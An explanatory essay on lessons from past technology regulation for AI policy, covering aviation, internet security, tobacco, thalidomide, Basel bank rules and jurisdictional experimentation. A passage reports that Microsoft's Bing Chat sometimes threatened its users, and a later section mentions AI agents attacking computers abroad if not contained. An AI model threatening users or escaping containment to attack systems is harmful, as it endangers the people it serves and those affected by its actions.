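American aviation companies asked for federal regulation. For more than 20 years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, almost anyone in the United States could build an aircraft and sell rides in it. More than 30 Post Office pilots died carrying the mail between 1918 and 1927. Investors and insurers were wary, most travellers still took the train, and some states had begun to write their own rules. Manufacturers thought a federal law would reassure the public, and a presidential board recommended one in 1925.

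The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, set traffic rules and investigate accidents. The department also built beacons and lit the air routes, and companies wanted this help at least as much as the rules. The number of airline passengers grew from about 6,000 in 1926 to 173,000 in 1929. Not all of this growth was due to the Act, because Congress had opened airmail to private companies in 1925 and Charles Lindbergh's flight across the Atlantic in 1927 made flying fashionable.

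The U.S. Commerce Department both promoted the aviation industry and investigated its crashes, an awkward combination. After a senator died in an airliner crash in 1935, critics blamed the department's navigation aids, and in 1938 Congress gave responsibility for air safety to a new agency.

Waiting until 1926 probably did limited harm, because so few people flew. Airlines also had a strong reason to want safer aircraft, since crashes were obvious to everyone and frightened away customers.

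### Did the United States miss a chance to secure the internet?

In the 1990s the US government chose to regulate the internet lightly. A 1996 law protected websites from most liability for what their users posted. In 1997 the Clinton administration said that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. Thierer and other supporters of permissionless innovation credit this policy for the success of American internet companies.

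The policy probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. In 2000 the European Union gave a narrower version of the same protection to companies that host other people's content, and far fewer very large internet companies grew up there. The American government had also intervened in the industry. It paid for the early network, broke up the AT&T telephone monopoly and stopped telephone companies from shutting out online services. Until about 2000 it also restricted exports of strong encryption, so many people abroad used web browsers with deliberately weak security.

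Bommasani and colleagues think the government missed an opportunity to make the internet secure. They point to a 1976 article that documented 339 computer-related crimes, with an average loss of $544,000. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10% of those computers within a day. Officials prosecuted Morris but did not fix the underlying weaknesses, and businesses then built on the same foundations. Bommasani and colleagues put consumer losses at 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP a year, though the same passage also gives the cost to the country as "millions of dollars annually", which would be far less. Both figures are estimates of total losses, and an earlier rule would have prevented only some of them.

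The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called this bad history when it reviewed a draft in 2025. In the mid-1970s the internet's basic protocol did not exist, and neither did smartphones or modern personal computers. The 1976 article mostly blamed badly organised operating systems, so a regulator acting on it might have had to control the design of computers as well as networks. The group thinks regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the problems, and telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue. It notes that governments backed OSI, a rival set of network standards that lost to the internet's. In its view, nobody can usefully plan for such a technology more than three or four years ahead.

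That objection is strong for the 1970s, though some specialists had seen the general danger. Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation warned in 1967 about the security of computers that many people use remotely. But a regulator could not have worked out from his warning which design to require. And the Morris worm spread through weak passwords and bugs in particular programs, which a more secure network protocol would not have fixed.

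The years after 1988 look more like a missed chance. The government funded a centre to coordinate responses to attacks, but it did little to hold software companies liable for insecure products. *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that federal law still defines software liability poorly, and that companies settle many disputes through licence agreements they wrote. It quotes two legal scholars who found no court that had treated a failure to write reasonably secure software as professional negligence.

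Congress could have clarified software liability in 1990 without predicting smartphones. A strict rule might have discouraged small developers and people who gave their software away, but Congress could have exempted them. The European Union did not agree to extend product liability to software until 2024.

### When companies hold the evidence

Some tobacco and fossil fuel companies knew more about the harm their products caused than they told the public. Bommasani and colleagues use these cases to argue that regulators who wait for evidence may be waiting for companies to disclose it.

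Studies published in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and in 1954 the American Cancer Society found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. When Congress required a warning on packets from 1966, the companies successfully lobbied for a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Legislators in South Dakota had proposed a skull and crossbones, but the weaker federal law overrode such state efforts. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled the states' lawsuits, and paid an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the next 25 years.

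In 1968 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, received a report that linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. In 1980 a Stanford University engineer warned the Institute's climate task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, the Institute published a booklet that promoted more fossil fuel use and played down the risk. ExxonMobil's scientists also forecast global warming fairly accurately while the company called such forecasts speculative.

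But secrecy explains only part of the delay. The main studies of smoking appeared in medical journals, and the US Surgeon General endorsed their conclusion in 1964. Academic climate forecasts agreed with ExxonMobil's. Governments moved slowly even after they had good public evidence, partly because companies worked hard to cast doubt on it. Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency alone would not have been enough and want independent experts to check what companies report.

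Secrecy could matter more for AI than it did for tobacco. Any epidemiologist could study smokers, but outsiders cannot test a model that a developer keeps to itself. Even after release, companies' terms of service have often prohibited safety research. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection. Major developers scored an average of 31% in an index that year for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15% for openness about how people use their models.

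People who commented on the draft objected that AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models, which tobacco companies did not. Bommasani and colleagues reply that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. A bigger limitation is that they looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, so their histories show how companies can delay a justified rule but not how often that happens. A company can also be right when it calls the evidence weak, as critics of the saccharin warning eventually proved to be.

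### Can a high bar of proof delay the proof?

A government may lack evidence partly because it has never required anyone to collect it. For this reason, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before regulating AI can keep that evidence from appearing. The paper responds to politicians and researchers who wanted AI policy to rest on observed harm, including the governor who vetoed California's bill in 2024.

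Their argument starts with who produces the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Lawyers also advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an injured customer could use the documents in court. Researchers learn more about harms that are easy to measure in a laboratory than about those that emerge slowly in society. A policymaker who relies on the existing evidence will probably neglect some risks.

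Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, for example by banning certain uses of a model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks or report serious incidents. They argue that poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 process rules.

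Casper and colleagues say the costs are usually low, because the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and a developer whose harmless model is covered by a registration rule by mistake only has to fill in some forms. That is convincing for registration but less so for all 15 measures together, especially for a smaller company that has made no such promises. To the worry that these measures would lead to stricter ones, they reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded people. That is fair as long as the information is reasonably complete, but incident reports could give legislators a lopsided picture because they record harms and not benefits.

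The history of the steamboat laws gives some support for their view, but also reason for caution. The Franklin Institute's research was cheap and useful, and Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have saved more lives than federal rules did. But the Institute's findings did little good until they reached the people who ran the boats. The 1838 Act also shows that a government can require inspections and learn little from them if it has few qualified inspectors and no common standard.

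Some of the researchers whom Casper and colleagues criticised have since moved closer to them. In 2024 Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that "highly committal" AI policies should meet a high standard of evidence. Five of those authors then worked on the California report, which cites Casper and colleagues and favours rules that generate evidence. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much proof a government needs before it restricts what companies can build or release.

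### The case for measuring marginal risk

One answer is that a government should first show that AI adds to the risks people already face, an addition researchers call marginal risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks. Bommasani and colleagues also want policymakers to ask what risk a model adds beyond older tools such as search engines.

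Suppose that 2% of determined amateurs can carry out some dangerous task with textbooks and a search engine, and 2.1% can do it if they also have a chatbot. Restricting the chatbot would prevent almost nothing, and the government would do better to control the materials they need. If the chatbot raised the figure to 10%, restrictions would be much easier to justify. A legislator who didn't know the 2% figure might blame AI for the whole 2.1%.

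The Internet Governance Project calls this test one of the good parts of the California report. The project argues that malware, voice cloning and biased decisions existed before frontier AI, and that regulators should deal with specific uses, such as flight control, instead of models in general. It also said in 2025 that frontier models had not fundamentally changed any of these harms. That now looks out of date for hacking, where the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* found robust evidence of risk.

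A government also has to decide which existing tools to compare a new model with. If the comparison includes last year's models, each release may look almost harmless while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose every new model raises an amateur's chance of success by half. Starting from 1%, the first release adds only half a percentage point, but after five releases the chance is 7.6%. A fixed baseline, such as the tools people had before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, would avoid this problem.

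If the harm would be irreversible, somebody also has to make the comparison before release, when only the developer can provide access to the model. A government that wants proof of marginal risk before restricting a model may therefore need an earlier rule that lets outsiders test it.

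## Do jurisdictions learn from one another's different rules?

A government that doubts a rule can wait while another government tries it. The best-known defence of this arrangement is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), reprinted by Teaching American History. In 1925 Oklahoma declared that making ice for sale was a public business and required a licence for it. Ernest Liebmann went into the business without one. The majority held that a state could not limit the number of ice makers to control competition. Brandeis argued that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

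Brandeis's claim that a state could experiment without risk to the rest of the country was true of ice factories, but it is not true of every technology. He also said little about how the other states would benefit. Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, object that an experiment that poses no risk to the rest of the country may also bring it no benefit. They also wonder why states would need to belong to a federation, since information crosses borders without one.

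### Who pays for the experiment?

*Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman 1980) gave the standard reply to Brandeis. A state that tries a policy bears the cost, and its politicians take the blame if the policy fails, while every other state can copy a success for free. Each state would therefore prefer another to go first, which economists call free-riding.

Callander and Harstad's 2013 working paper gives a numerical example of how a neighbour's trial can discourage a state from running its own. A new policy has a one in three chance of succeeding, success is worth 1 to a state, and a trial costs 0.25. A state on its own runs the trial because it expects a benefit of 0.33. But if a very similar neighbour is running a trial too, the state's own trial helps it only when it succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 1/3 × 2/3, or 0.22, which is less than 0.25, so the state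 does better to wait. The second trial would still be worthwhile for the two states together, because both could use the result and twice 0.22 is more than 0.25.

Cai and Treisman (2007) argue in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* that the more states there are, the more each is tempted to wait for others to experiment. They add that experiments don't require states to set their own rules, because a central government can try different policies in different regions. China did this in 1980, when it opened four special economic zones to foreign investors before extending market reforms to the rest of the country.

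Other economists are more optimistic about independent states. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, finds that when many policies are available, a state learns more from trying something new than from repeating its neighbour's trial, so the wish to learn from others can produce more variety. *On the Incentives to Experiment in Federations* (2005) adds that state politicians who want federal office may try new policies to show voters how able they are.

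### Would states choose useful experiments?

Callander and Harstad's main contribution is to ask which policies states try, as well as how many they try. Their model has two states with different ideal policies, such as a more generous and a less generous health scheme. Each state picks a policy and decides whether to pay for a trial. Both states then see the results, and each adopts either its own policy or its neighbour's. The further a policy is from a state's ideal, the more the state loses by adopting it.

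Two states would both do best if each moved its experiment part of the way towards the other's preferred policy, because each could then make better use of the other's success. States left to themselves may do the opposite. Each knows that a neighbour who likes its policy will wait and copy it, so each picks a policy that the neighbour dislikes enough to run its own trial, even though it may then have to live with a policy it likes less.

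In the numerical example, a state's loss is the square of the distance between the policy and its ideal, so a policy one unit away cancels the whole benefit of a success. If the two states' ideals are 0.4 apart, their experiments should be about 0.22 apart, but in equilibrium they are 0.63 apart. If the ideals are less than 0.24 apart, only one state experiments. If they are 0.5 or more apart, neither state is tempted to wait, and each tries its ideal policy. Two states whose ideals are 0.5 apart do better in this example than two identical states.

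Callander and Harstad suggest that a central government let states experiment first and later impose one state's policy on all of them. Each state then has a reason to make its own experiment succeed, since it could otherwise have to adopt a neighbour's policy, and it may choose an experiment with wider appeal. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2015), Callander says such guidance is "exactly what's needed" for states to work as laboratories.

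The model supports him only under narrow conditions. Later harmonisation helps when each trial is more likely to fail than to succeed and the states prefer similar policies, less than 0.35 apart in the example. It stops helping once the number of states reaches one divided by the chance of success. With 50 states, it helps only if each trial has less than a 2% chance of succeeding. A large benefit from uniformity itself, such as a bigger market, would strengthen the case for harmonising. But a central government that imposed one policy before the trials would have no results to choose from.

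In the model, if a state that copies a successful policy pays the state that developed it, the right payment produces the best outcome for both, which harmonisation never does. Real governments rarely pay each other for policies, but a central government can share the cost of trying them.

### Did American states copy what worked?

Volden (2006) tested Brandeis's idea on the Children's Health Insurance Program in *States as Policy Laboratories*. Congress created the programme in 1997 to insure children from low-income families who did not qualify for Medicaid, the existing programme for the poor, and set aside over $4 billion for the first year. States could expand Medicaid, set up a separate scheme or combine the two, and they had considerable freedom to decide who qualified.

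Volden compared pairs of states in each year from 1998 to 2001 to see whether the first state had changed its scheme to resemble the second's. Each of the 50 states can copy any of the other 49, which makes 2,450 pairs a year. That is enough to test whether states copy successful schemes more often than failing ones, and whether they mainly copy states similar to themselves.

One study found strong evidence that states were more likely to copy successful policies than failing ones. Success mattered more when a change cut costs than when it raised them, and more when a legislature made the change than when an agency did. States also copied others with similar politics, populations and budgets, rather than simply following their neighbours.

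This is encouraging, but the conditions were unusually good. Every state had the same goal, national surveys counted uninsured children everywhere, and the federal government paid most of the bill, so states had less reason to wait. Volden and two co-authors also later showed that it can be hard to tell whether one state copied another or both reached the same conclusion separately. If states learn mostly from similar states, a good policy may never reach the others. A legislature that notices a policy's success mainly when the policy saves money may also be slow to copy a safety rule that works but costs more.

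### Did Europe overtake the United States?

Europe and the United States have often regulated the same risks differently, so comparing them might show how far large jurisdictions move towards each other. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) tested the common belief that Europe acts earlier and more strictly. Earlier authors had mostly argued from famous cases. Hammitt and colleagues instead drew 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878, which they made by collecting almost 12,000 mentions of risks from published lists, removing those from other regions and merging duplicates.

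Two of the researchers then separately judged whether Europe or the United States had the stricter rules on each risk in every year from 1970 to 2004, and settled their differences by discussion. For each year, a risk was scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. The researchers also weighted each score by how confident they were in it.

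The average over the whole period was 0.04 with these weights and −0.02 without them, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. After about 1990 the average shifted modestly towards Europe. Between the first five years and the last five, it rose as much as it would have if three to six of the 100 risks had switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. The individual risks followed many different paths:

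| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Risks | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Equal throughout | 33 | No information on 12 of them |
| Same side always stricter | 20 | Europe 11, United States 9 |
| Shift towards Europe | 21 | Europe overtook the United States in 5 |
| Shift towards the United States | 14 | The United States overtook Europe in 1 |
| Back and forth, or other | 12 | |

The random draw protects the study from the choice of convenient examples, but it also means that sake, jewellery and snowboarding each count as much as air pollution in the list of scores in Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*. Four of the 100 entries concern genetic engineering and have identical scores, so they are hardly separate cases. Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge that they scored the law as written and not its enforcement. They also had better access to old American rules than to old European ones,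 which could make Europe look laxer in the 1970s than it was.

The political scientist David Vogel disagreed in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), arguing that the United States generally had the stricter rules until about 1990 and Europe has had them since. He attributed the change to shifts in public opinion, political leaders' preferences and the criteria for making policy.

In *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) replied that only five of the 100 risks fit Vogel's pattern of Europe overtaking the United States. Vogel had examined GM food, chemicals and other prominent cases without showing that they were typical. The two sides agreed on nearly all the cases they both studied, with mad cow disease as the exception. In *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) had already found that which side was stricter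 could vary within a single industry. Europe was stricter about hormones in beef, but the United States was stricter about the risk of mad cow disease in donated blood.

In his defence, Vogel said he had studied important risks caused mainly by business. Wiener and colleagues then made a preliminary count and classed at least 80 of their 100 risks as business-caused. All five reversals were among them, so counting only business-caused risks raised the share of reversals only from 5% to 6%. Vogel also suggested that weighting the risks by importance would show a larger shift. Wiener and colleagues called this highly implausible, and pointed out that the United States had become stricter on tobacco and fine particles in the air, which kill very large numbers of people.

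Wiener and colleagues have the better evidence against a general reversal, but they dismiss too quickly the point that some risks may matter more than others. The small average shift is the net result of 21 risks moving one way and 14 moving the other. If the 21 mattered twice as much as all the rest, the shift would grow from 0.11 to about 0.31, on a scale from −1 to +1. Nobody has shown that they do, but the difference in importance would not have to be extraordinary to change the result.

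In nine cases, the two sides' rules began at different levels of strictness and ended up equal. In 20 they began equal and then diverged, and in another 20 the same side stayed stricter for all 35 years. If the two sides had learned from each other by regularly adopting whichever rule worked better, more of these gaps should have closed. But some gaps may reflect different values or conditions, and a new gap opens whenever one side acts first.

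Governments can also learn how to regulate without ending up equally strict. Wiener and colleagues describe how American agencies began to assess the costs and benefits of new rules and the EU adopted a similar practice from 2001. But the 100 scores cannot show whether American or European rules worked better, because they measure strictness rather than illness, accidents or costs.

### Thalidomide

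Governments learned much more from their different rules in the case of thalidomide, a sedative that the company Grünenthal began selling in West Germany in October 1957. Pharmacies there sold it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. A British company began selling it in 1958. In both countries, companies could start selling a medicine without a regulator's approval. The United States had required companies to submit evidence of safety since 1938, but a company could start selling after 60 days if the FDA raised no objection.

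In September 1960 an American company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the agency's medical reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage after taking the drug for months. She then asked the company for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy, which the company did not have. In November 1961 the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked the drug to a wave of babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and its German maker, Grünenthal, withdrew it within two weeks.

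By the usual estimate, thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, including about 5,000 in West Germany and 2,000 in Britain. Many died in infancy. The FDA counted 17 affected children in the United States. The company that hoped to sell the drug there had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors to try on their patients, and some women had obtained the drug abroad. The company had hoped to begin sales in March 1961. The United States had about four times as many births a year as West Germany, so even nine months of sales would probably have harmed thousands of children.

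In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill had begun as an attempt to lower drug prices and was stalled until newspapers reported Kelsey's story that July. Under the new law, companies had to wait for the FDA's approval and could no longer sell a drug just because the agency had not objected. They also had to show in controlled studies that a drug worked, report side effects, and in most cases obtain consent from the people they tested it on.

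Several features made the comparison informative. Limb defects of this kind were very rare and obvious at birth, so doctors noticed when they suddenly became common. The defects appeared within nine months of conception, and one product caused them. The populations were separate, since a tablet sold in Hamburg could not injure a child in Ohio unless somebody carried it there. Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s, lacked most of these features. It caused a rare cancer in some of their daughters, but only in their teens or later, and researchers did not identify the link until 1971.

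Even so, thalidomide is weaker evidence for the American rule than its fame suggests. Canada also reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, but it allowed thalidomide in late 1960. The United States owed much of its better outcome to one careful reviewer, Kelsey, who also had evidence from British patients that the drug damaged nerves. Rose-Ackerman's free-riding was the right policy here for the country that waited. But if every country had waited, researchers could have learned about the nerve damage only from trials.

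The 1962 US law required companies to prove that a drug worked, but the thalidomide disaster did not show whether that requirement was useful. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the requirement would not have kept it off the market. Later comparisons suggested that the stricter law delayed new medicines. In 1973 the pharmacologist William Wardell found that they often reached British patients before American ones. Researchers still argue over how much of this delay the law caused, but the delay would have been much harder to see without a country that approved drugs faster.

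Other governments eventually copied the idea of checking medicines before sale. Britain set up a committee to review the safety of new drugs in 1963, but relied on companies' cooperation until an Act of 1968 made licensing compulsory. West Germany, where thalidomide had harmed the most children, did not pass a law requiring proof of safety and effectiveness until 1976.

### What learning requires

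Jurisdictions can learn from one another's rules only if those rules differ in practice, as they did when West German women could buy thalidomide at a pharmacy and American women could not. A difference on paper may mean much less if nobody enforces the stricter law, and it may disappear in practice if companies follow that law everywhere. If an AI developer builds one model to satisfy the most demanding jurisdiction and releases it worldwide, researchers have little to compare.

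The outcomes must also be comparable. Researchers must measure the same harm in the same way, in populations that are otherwise similar or whose differences they can adjust for. They cannot do this for some harms because those harms reach everyone. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Fabry and Garbasso report that American consumption of the two main CFCs fell by about 45% between 1974 and 1985, while Europe's rose by 10%. Nobody could compare the damage under the two policies, because both regions are under the same ozone layer. But other governments could see that Americans managed without the sprays. Governments can similarly learn from different rules what people give up by taking a precaution, even when they cannot learn whether it prevents a catastrophe.

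Someone also has to collect and share the results. Kelsey learned about nerve damage from a published letter, and Volden had figures from every state. Reports of AI incidents will be hard to compare if one government counts only deaths and another counts near misses. A jurisdiction that requires reports may look more dangerous than one that doesn't because it hears about more incidents.

Callander and Harstad find that sharing has a drawback because easier copying makes waiting more attractive. The effect is small in their numerical example. When the states' ideal policies are 0.4 apart, the best outcome occurs if a state that copies a success gains about 91% of its value instead of all of it. For a dangerous technology, hiding safety findings to encourage more experiments would not be worthwhile, and paying the states that go first would be better.

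Finally, governments must be free to act on what they have learned. A common standard that forbids its members to go further can prevent them from copying a stricter rule that works elsewhere, and so can a statute that is hard to amend. Even a government that is legally free to act may do so slowly. Canada left thalidomide on sale until March 1962, three months after the companies in West Germany and Britain withdrew it.

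## When is one common rule safer than many different ones?

A common rule can stop governments from comparing alternatives, and if it is wrong, it is wrong everywhere at once. Critics of harmonisation usually point to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks around the world followed the same capital rules, and many had bought the same kind of American mortgage investment. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that the two are connected.

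### How a common rule steered banks into the same assets

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before anyone who lent to the bank loses anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors, agreed on minimum capital rules for international banks. A bank needed capital equal to 8% of its assets, after multiplying each asset by a risk weight. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, gives the capital a bank needed before the crisis for different assets:

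| $1,000 of this asset | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to a business | 100% | $80 |
| Mortgage | 50% | $40 |
| Mortgage-backed security with a good credit rating | 20% | $16 |
| US government bond | 0% | $0 |

A mortgage-backed security gives its owner a share of the payments on a pool of mortgages. With $40 of capital, a bank could hold either a $1,000 mortgage or $2,500 of these securities. Suppose both earned 1% a year after the bank's borrowing costs. The mortgage would earn $10, or 25% of the capital behind it, and the securities would earn $25, or 62.5%.

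Low weights for mortgages made sense in the 1980s, when lenders mostly gave mortgages to people with good credit. By the mid-2000s they were also making many subprime loans, to people with poor credit who could often repay only if house prices kept rising. Rating agencies gave securities built on these loans the same high ratings as before, so banks needed no extra capital for them. When house prices fell in 2007, investors stopped lending to banks because they couldn't tell which ones held the bad loans. Banks that had bought the securities with short-term loans then had to sell into a falling market, and many sold at the same time because regulators had encouraged them to use the same type of risk model.

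Romano's best evidence is that banks, on average, held more of these securities than investors outside the Basel rules did (insurers, pension funds, mutual funds and hedge funds). The exposure was also international. Commercial banks sponsored $714 billion of short-term dollar debt that typically funded such securities, and banks from outside the United States sponsored $412 billion of it. Romano said in a lecture that without the common incentives, "maybe the crisis would have been contained in the U.S." (reported in Global Network for Advanced Management, *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?*, 2015).

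### How much of the crisis did Basel cause?

The Basel rules' role in the 2008 financial crisis is uncertain because the crisis had many other causes. Specialised companies outside the rules made many of the subprime loans, and American politicians of both parties wanted more people on low incomes to own homes. Two of the most famous failures, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, were not commercial banks.

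Banks also tend to imitate each other even without a rule. *Appreciating diversity* cites the economists Goodhart and Wagner, who point out that a government is more likely to rescue banks that fail together, so each bank has a reason to take the same risks as the rest. Romano accepts this but argues that the low weights showed banks which assets to herd into.

A detail in Romano's footnotes weakens her example. The $16 figure came from the second accord, not the 1988 one, and American banks were only starting to adopt the second accord when the crisis began. They could already use credit ratings in this way because American regulators had separately written a rule that allowed it. So the United States could have made part of the error without any international agreement. But the first accord required no capital for the short-term debt that banks issued through separate vehicles, and every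 country that adopted the accord shared that gap.

The harmonised rules also allowed differences between banks and between countries. Under the second accord, large banks could calculate risk with their own models. According to Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements*, a later exercise found that the average risk weights these models gave to mortgage portfolios ranged from 5.2% to 80.2%. Basel set only a minimum, so countries could set stricter rules. The United States already had an additional limit on borrowing before the crisis. GlobalCapital's *What happened to the dream of consistent regulation?* reports that the United States, Britain and Switzerland went further afterwards because they wanted tougher rules than other countries would accept.

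Romano's explanation is therefore plausible for how the losses spread, and weaker for why the housing bubble grew.

In *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014), Romano proposed letting countries depart from the Basel rules. The other members would review each proposed alternative, monitor the effects of any they approved, and withdraw permission if it made a global crisis more likely. A country might, for example, replace the risk weights with a simple leverage ratio, which requires the same capital for every type of asset and so gives banks no reason to prefer mortgages.

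The usual objection to regulatory diversity is arbitrage. The Basel Committee wanted common rules partly so that banks from lenient countries could not undercut the rest, and a country could present a lax rule as an experiment. Romano's peer review is meant to catch this, but it relies on regulators assessing the risk to the whole financial system, which she says they can't do well. She cites a survey that found 31 measures of that risk, and doubts that any of them would predict the next crisis. The reviewers might therefore approve a dangerous departure or block a good one. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* proposes keeping one rule but requiring more capital from banks whose activities closely track everyone else's. That targets herding directly, though regulators would still have to measure it.

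### What changes when five rules replace one

Suppose five jurisdictions each choose a rule that has a 0.2 probability of failing, and that the failures are independent. All five fail with probability 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 1 in 3,000. At least one fails with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67. If they share one rule instead, all five fail together with probability 0.2, and otherwise none fails.

Five different rules are far safer than one common rule if a single good rule protects everyone. For example, if five jurisdictions each test the same AI model in their own way, and the developer withdraws it worldwide when any of them finds a serious danger, people are harmed only if all five tests miss the danger. But five rules are much more dangerous than one if a single bad rule exposes everyone, which economists call a weakest-link problem. If each rule has an independent 0.2 chance of being bad,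 the probability of harm rises from 0.2 with one rule to 0.67 with five.

If each rule has a 20% chance of failing and the harm stays where the rule failed, an average of one jurisdiction out of five fails whether or not they share a rule (5 × 0.2 = 1). Different rules only make it less likely that all five fail at once. That helps if five simultaneous failures are more than five times as bad as one, as they probably are in banking, where a country with sound banks can lend to a country without them. The jurisdictions whose rules work also show the others which rule to copy.

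Real governments don't fail independently. They read the same studies, consult the same companies and borrow each other's drafts. Suppose there is some chance that all five end up with what is in effect the same rule, and that otherwise they choose independently:

| | All five fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent rules | 0.03% | 67% |
| 10% chance that all choose the same rule | 2% | 63% |
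| 50% chance that all choose the same rule | 10% | 44% |
| One shared rule | 20% | 20% |

Even a 10% chance of a common choice makes total failure about 63 times as likely, while barely reducing the chance of at least one failure. Five laws that look different but rest on the same untested assumption therefore protect against total failure much less than the first row suggests, and they still leave nearly all of the weakest-link danger.

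A shared rule may also be better than the ones it replaces, because governments can pool their experts to write it, or worse, because they can weaken it until everyone will sign. For a weakest-link harm, a shared rule is safer than five independent ones as long as its chance of failing is below 67%, so even quite a poor one can be an improvement. This assumes that every jurisdiction enforces it.

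### Sorting AI harms by how they spread

A biased hiring tool does mostly local harm. If employers in one country use software that rejects qualified women, the victims are the people who apply for jobs there. Another country can protect its own applicants with a better rule, even if its employers buy the same software. Different rules for hiring tools are therefore fairly safe, and researchers can compare the results.

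Model theft is close to a pure weakest-link problem, because a thief needs only one badly guarded copy and can then use it from anywhere. In March 2023 somebody leaked LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, and other developers soon built many new models from it. Suppose four jurisdictions remove the risk of theft completely, but a fifth has a 50% chance of losing an equally dangerous model. Everyone still faces a 50% risk, so the first four would do better to help the fifth improve its security.

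The threat of AI agents attacking computers abroad calls for both common and varied rules. An agent is a system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs or sending messages. If the country where it runs has weak rules for containing it, computers everywhere are exposed, so containment rules need a common minimum. But other countries can also require their hospitals and power companies to defend themselves, and variety is useful in those requirements. If every country required the same security software, an agent that found one flaw in it could get in everywhere.

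The safety of a common rule also depends on what it requires. A common leverage ratio, for example, would not have pushed banks into the same assets. A common duty to report serious AI incidents would likewise leave developers free to build different safeguards, whereas requiring them all to use one named safety technique would leave all their models open to the same trick.

### Regulatory arbitrage and the race to the bottom

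A jurisdiction with weak rules may also attract companies. Ringe (2016) describes how regulatory arbitrage in finance can start a race to the bottom. Governments relax their rules when firms leave or threaten to, and if each government does this in turn, they can all end up with weaker rules than any of them wanted.

Suppose two countries host equal shares of an AI industry worth 10 in total to them, and a safety rule is worth 4 to the residents of each country that has it. If both have the rule, each gets 5 + 4 = 9. If one country drops its rule and the whole industry moves there, that country gets 10 and the other is left with 4. Each country does better by dropping its rule whatever the other does, so both drop it and end up with 5. But if fewer than 80% of the stricter country's companies would leave, neither country gains by dropping the rule.

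AI companies can't always escape a rule by moving, because many laws apply wherever a company sells its product. A developer that leaves France for Dubai still has to follow EU rules for its European customers. In a 2025 ProMarket article, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write that such a company can comply, evade the rule and see whether the regulator reacts, or leave the market. Escaping a rule by moving is easier when the rule covers activity inside the company, such as how it trains a model or guards the weights, and applies only where that activity takes place. Such rules are also the most relevant to theft.

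So far there is more evidence of companies threatening to move than of companies moving, though a threat can still weaken a law if legislators believe it. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, and a few days later he said it had no plans to go. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but the group stressed shortages of capital and talent in its evidence.

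Some scholars welcome this competition. Ringe argues that it helps governments discover efficient rules, which international harmonisation would not do. Romano goes further and calls arbitrage a hedge, because firms that escape a mistaken rule may survive when it fails. This argument is reasonable for rules that protect a firm's own customers or investors, but weak for rules against weakest-link harms, because a firm that escapes those rules endangers everyone else.

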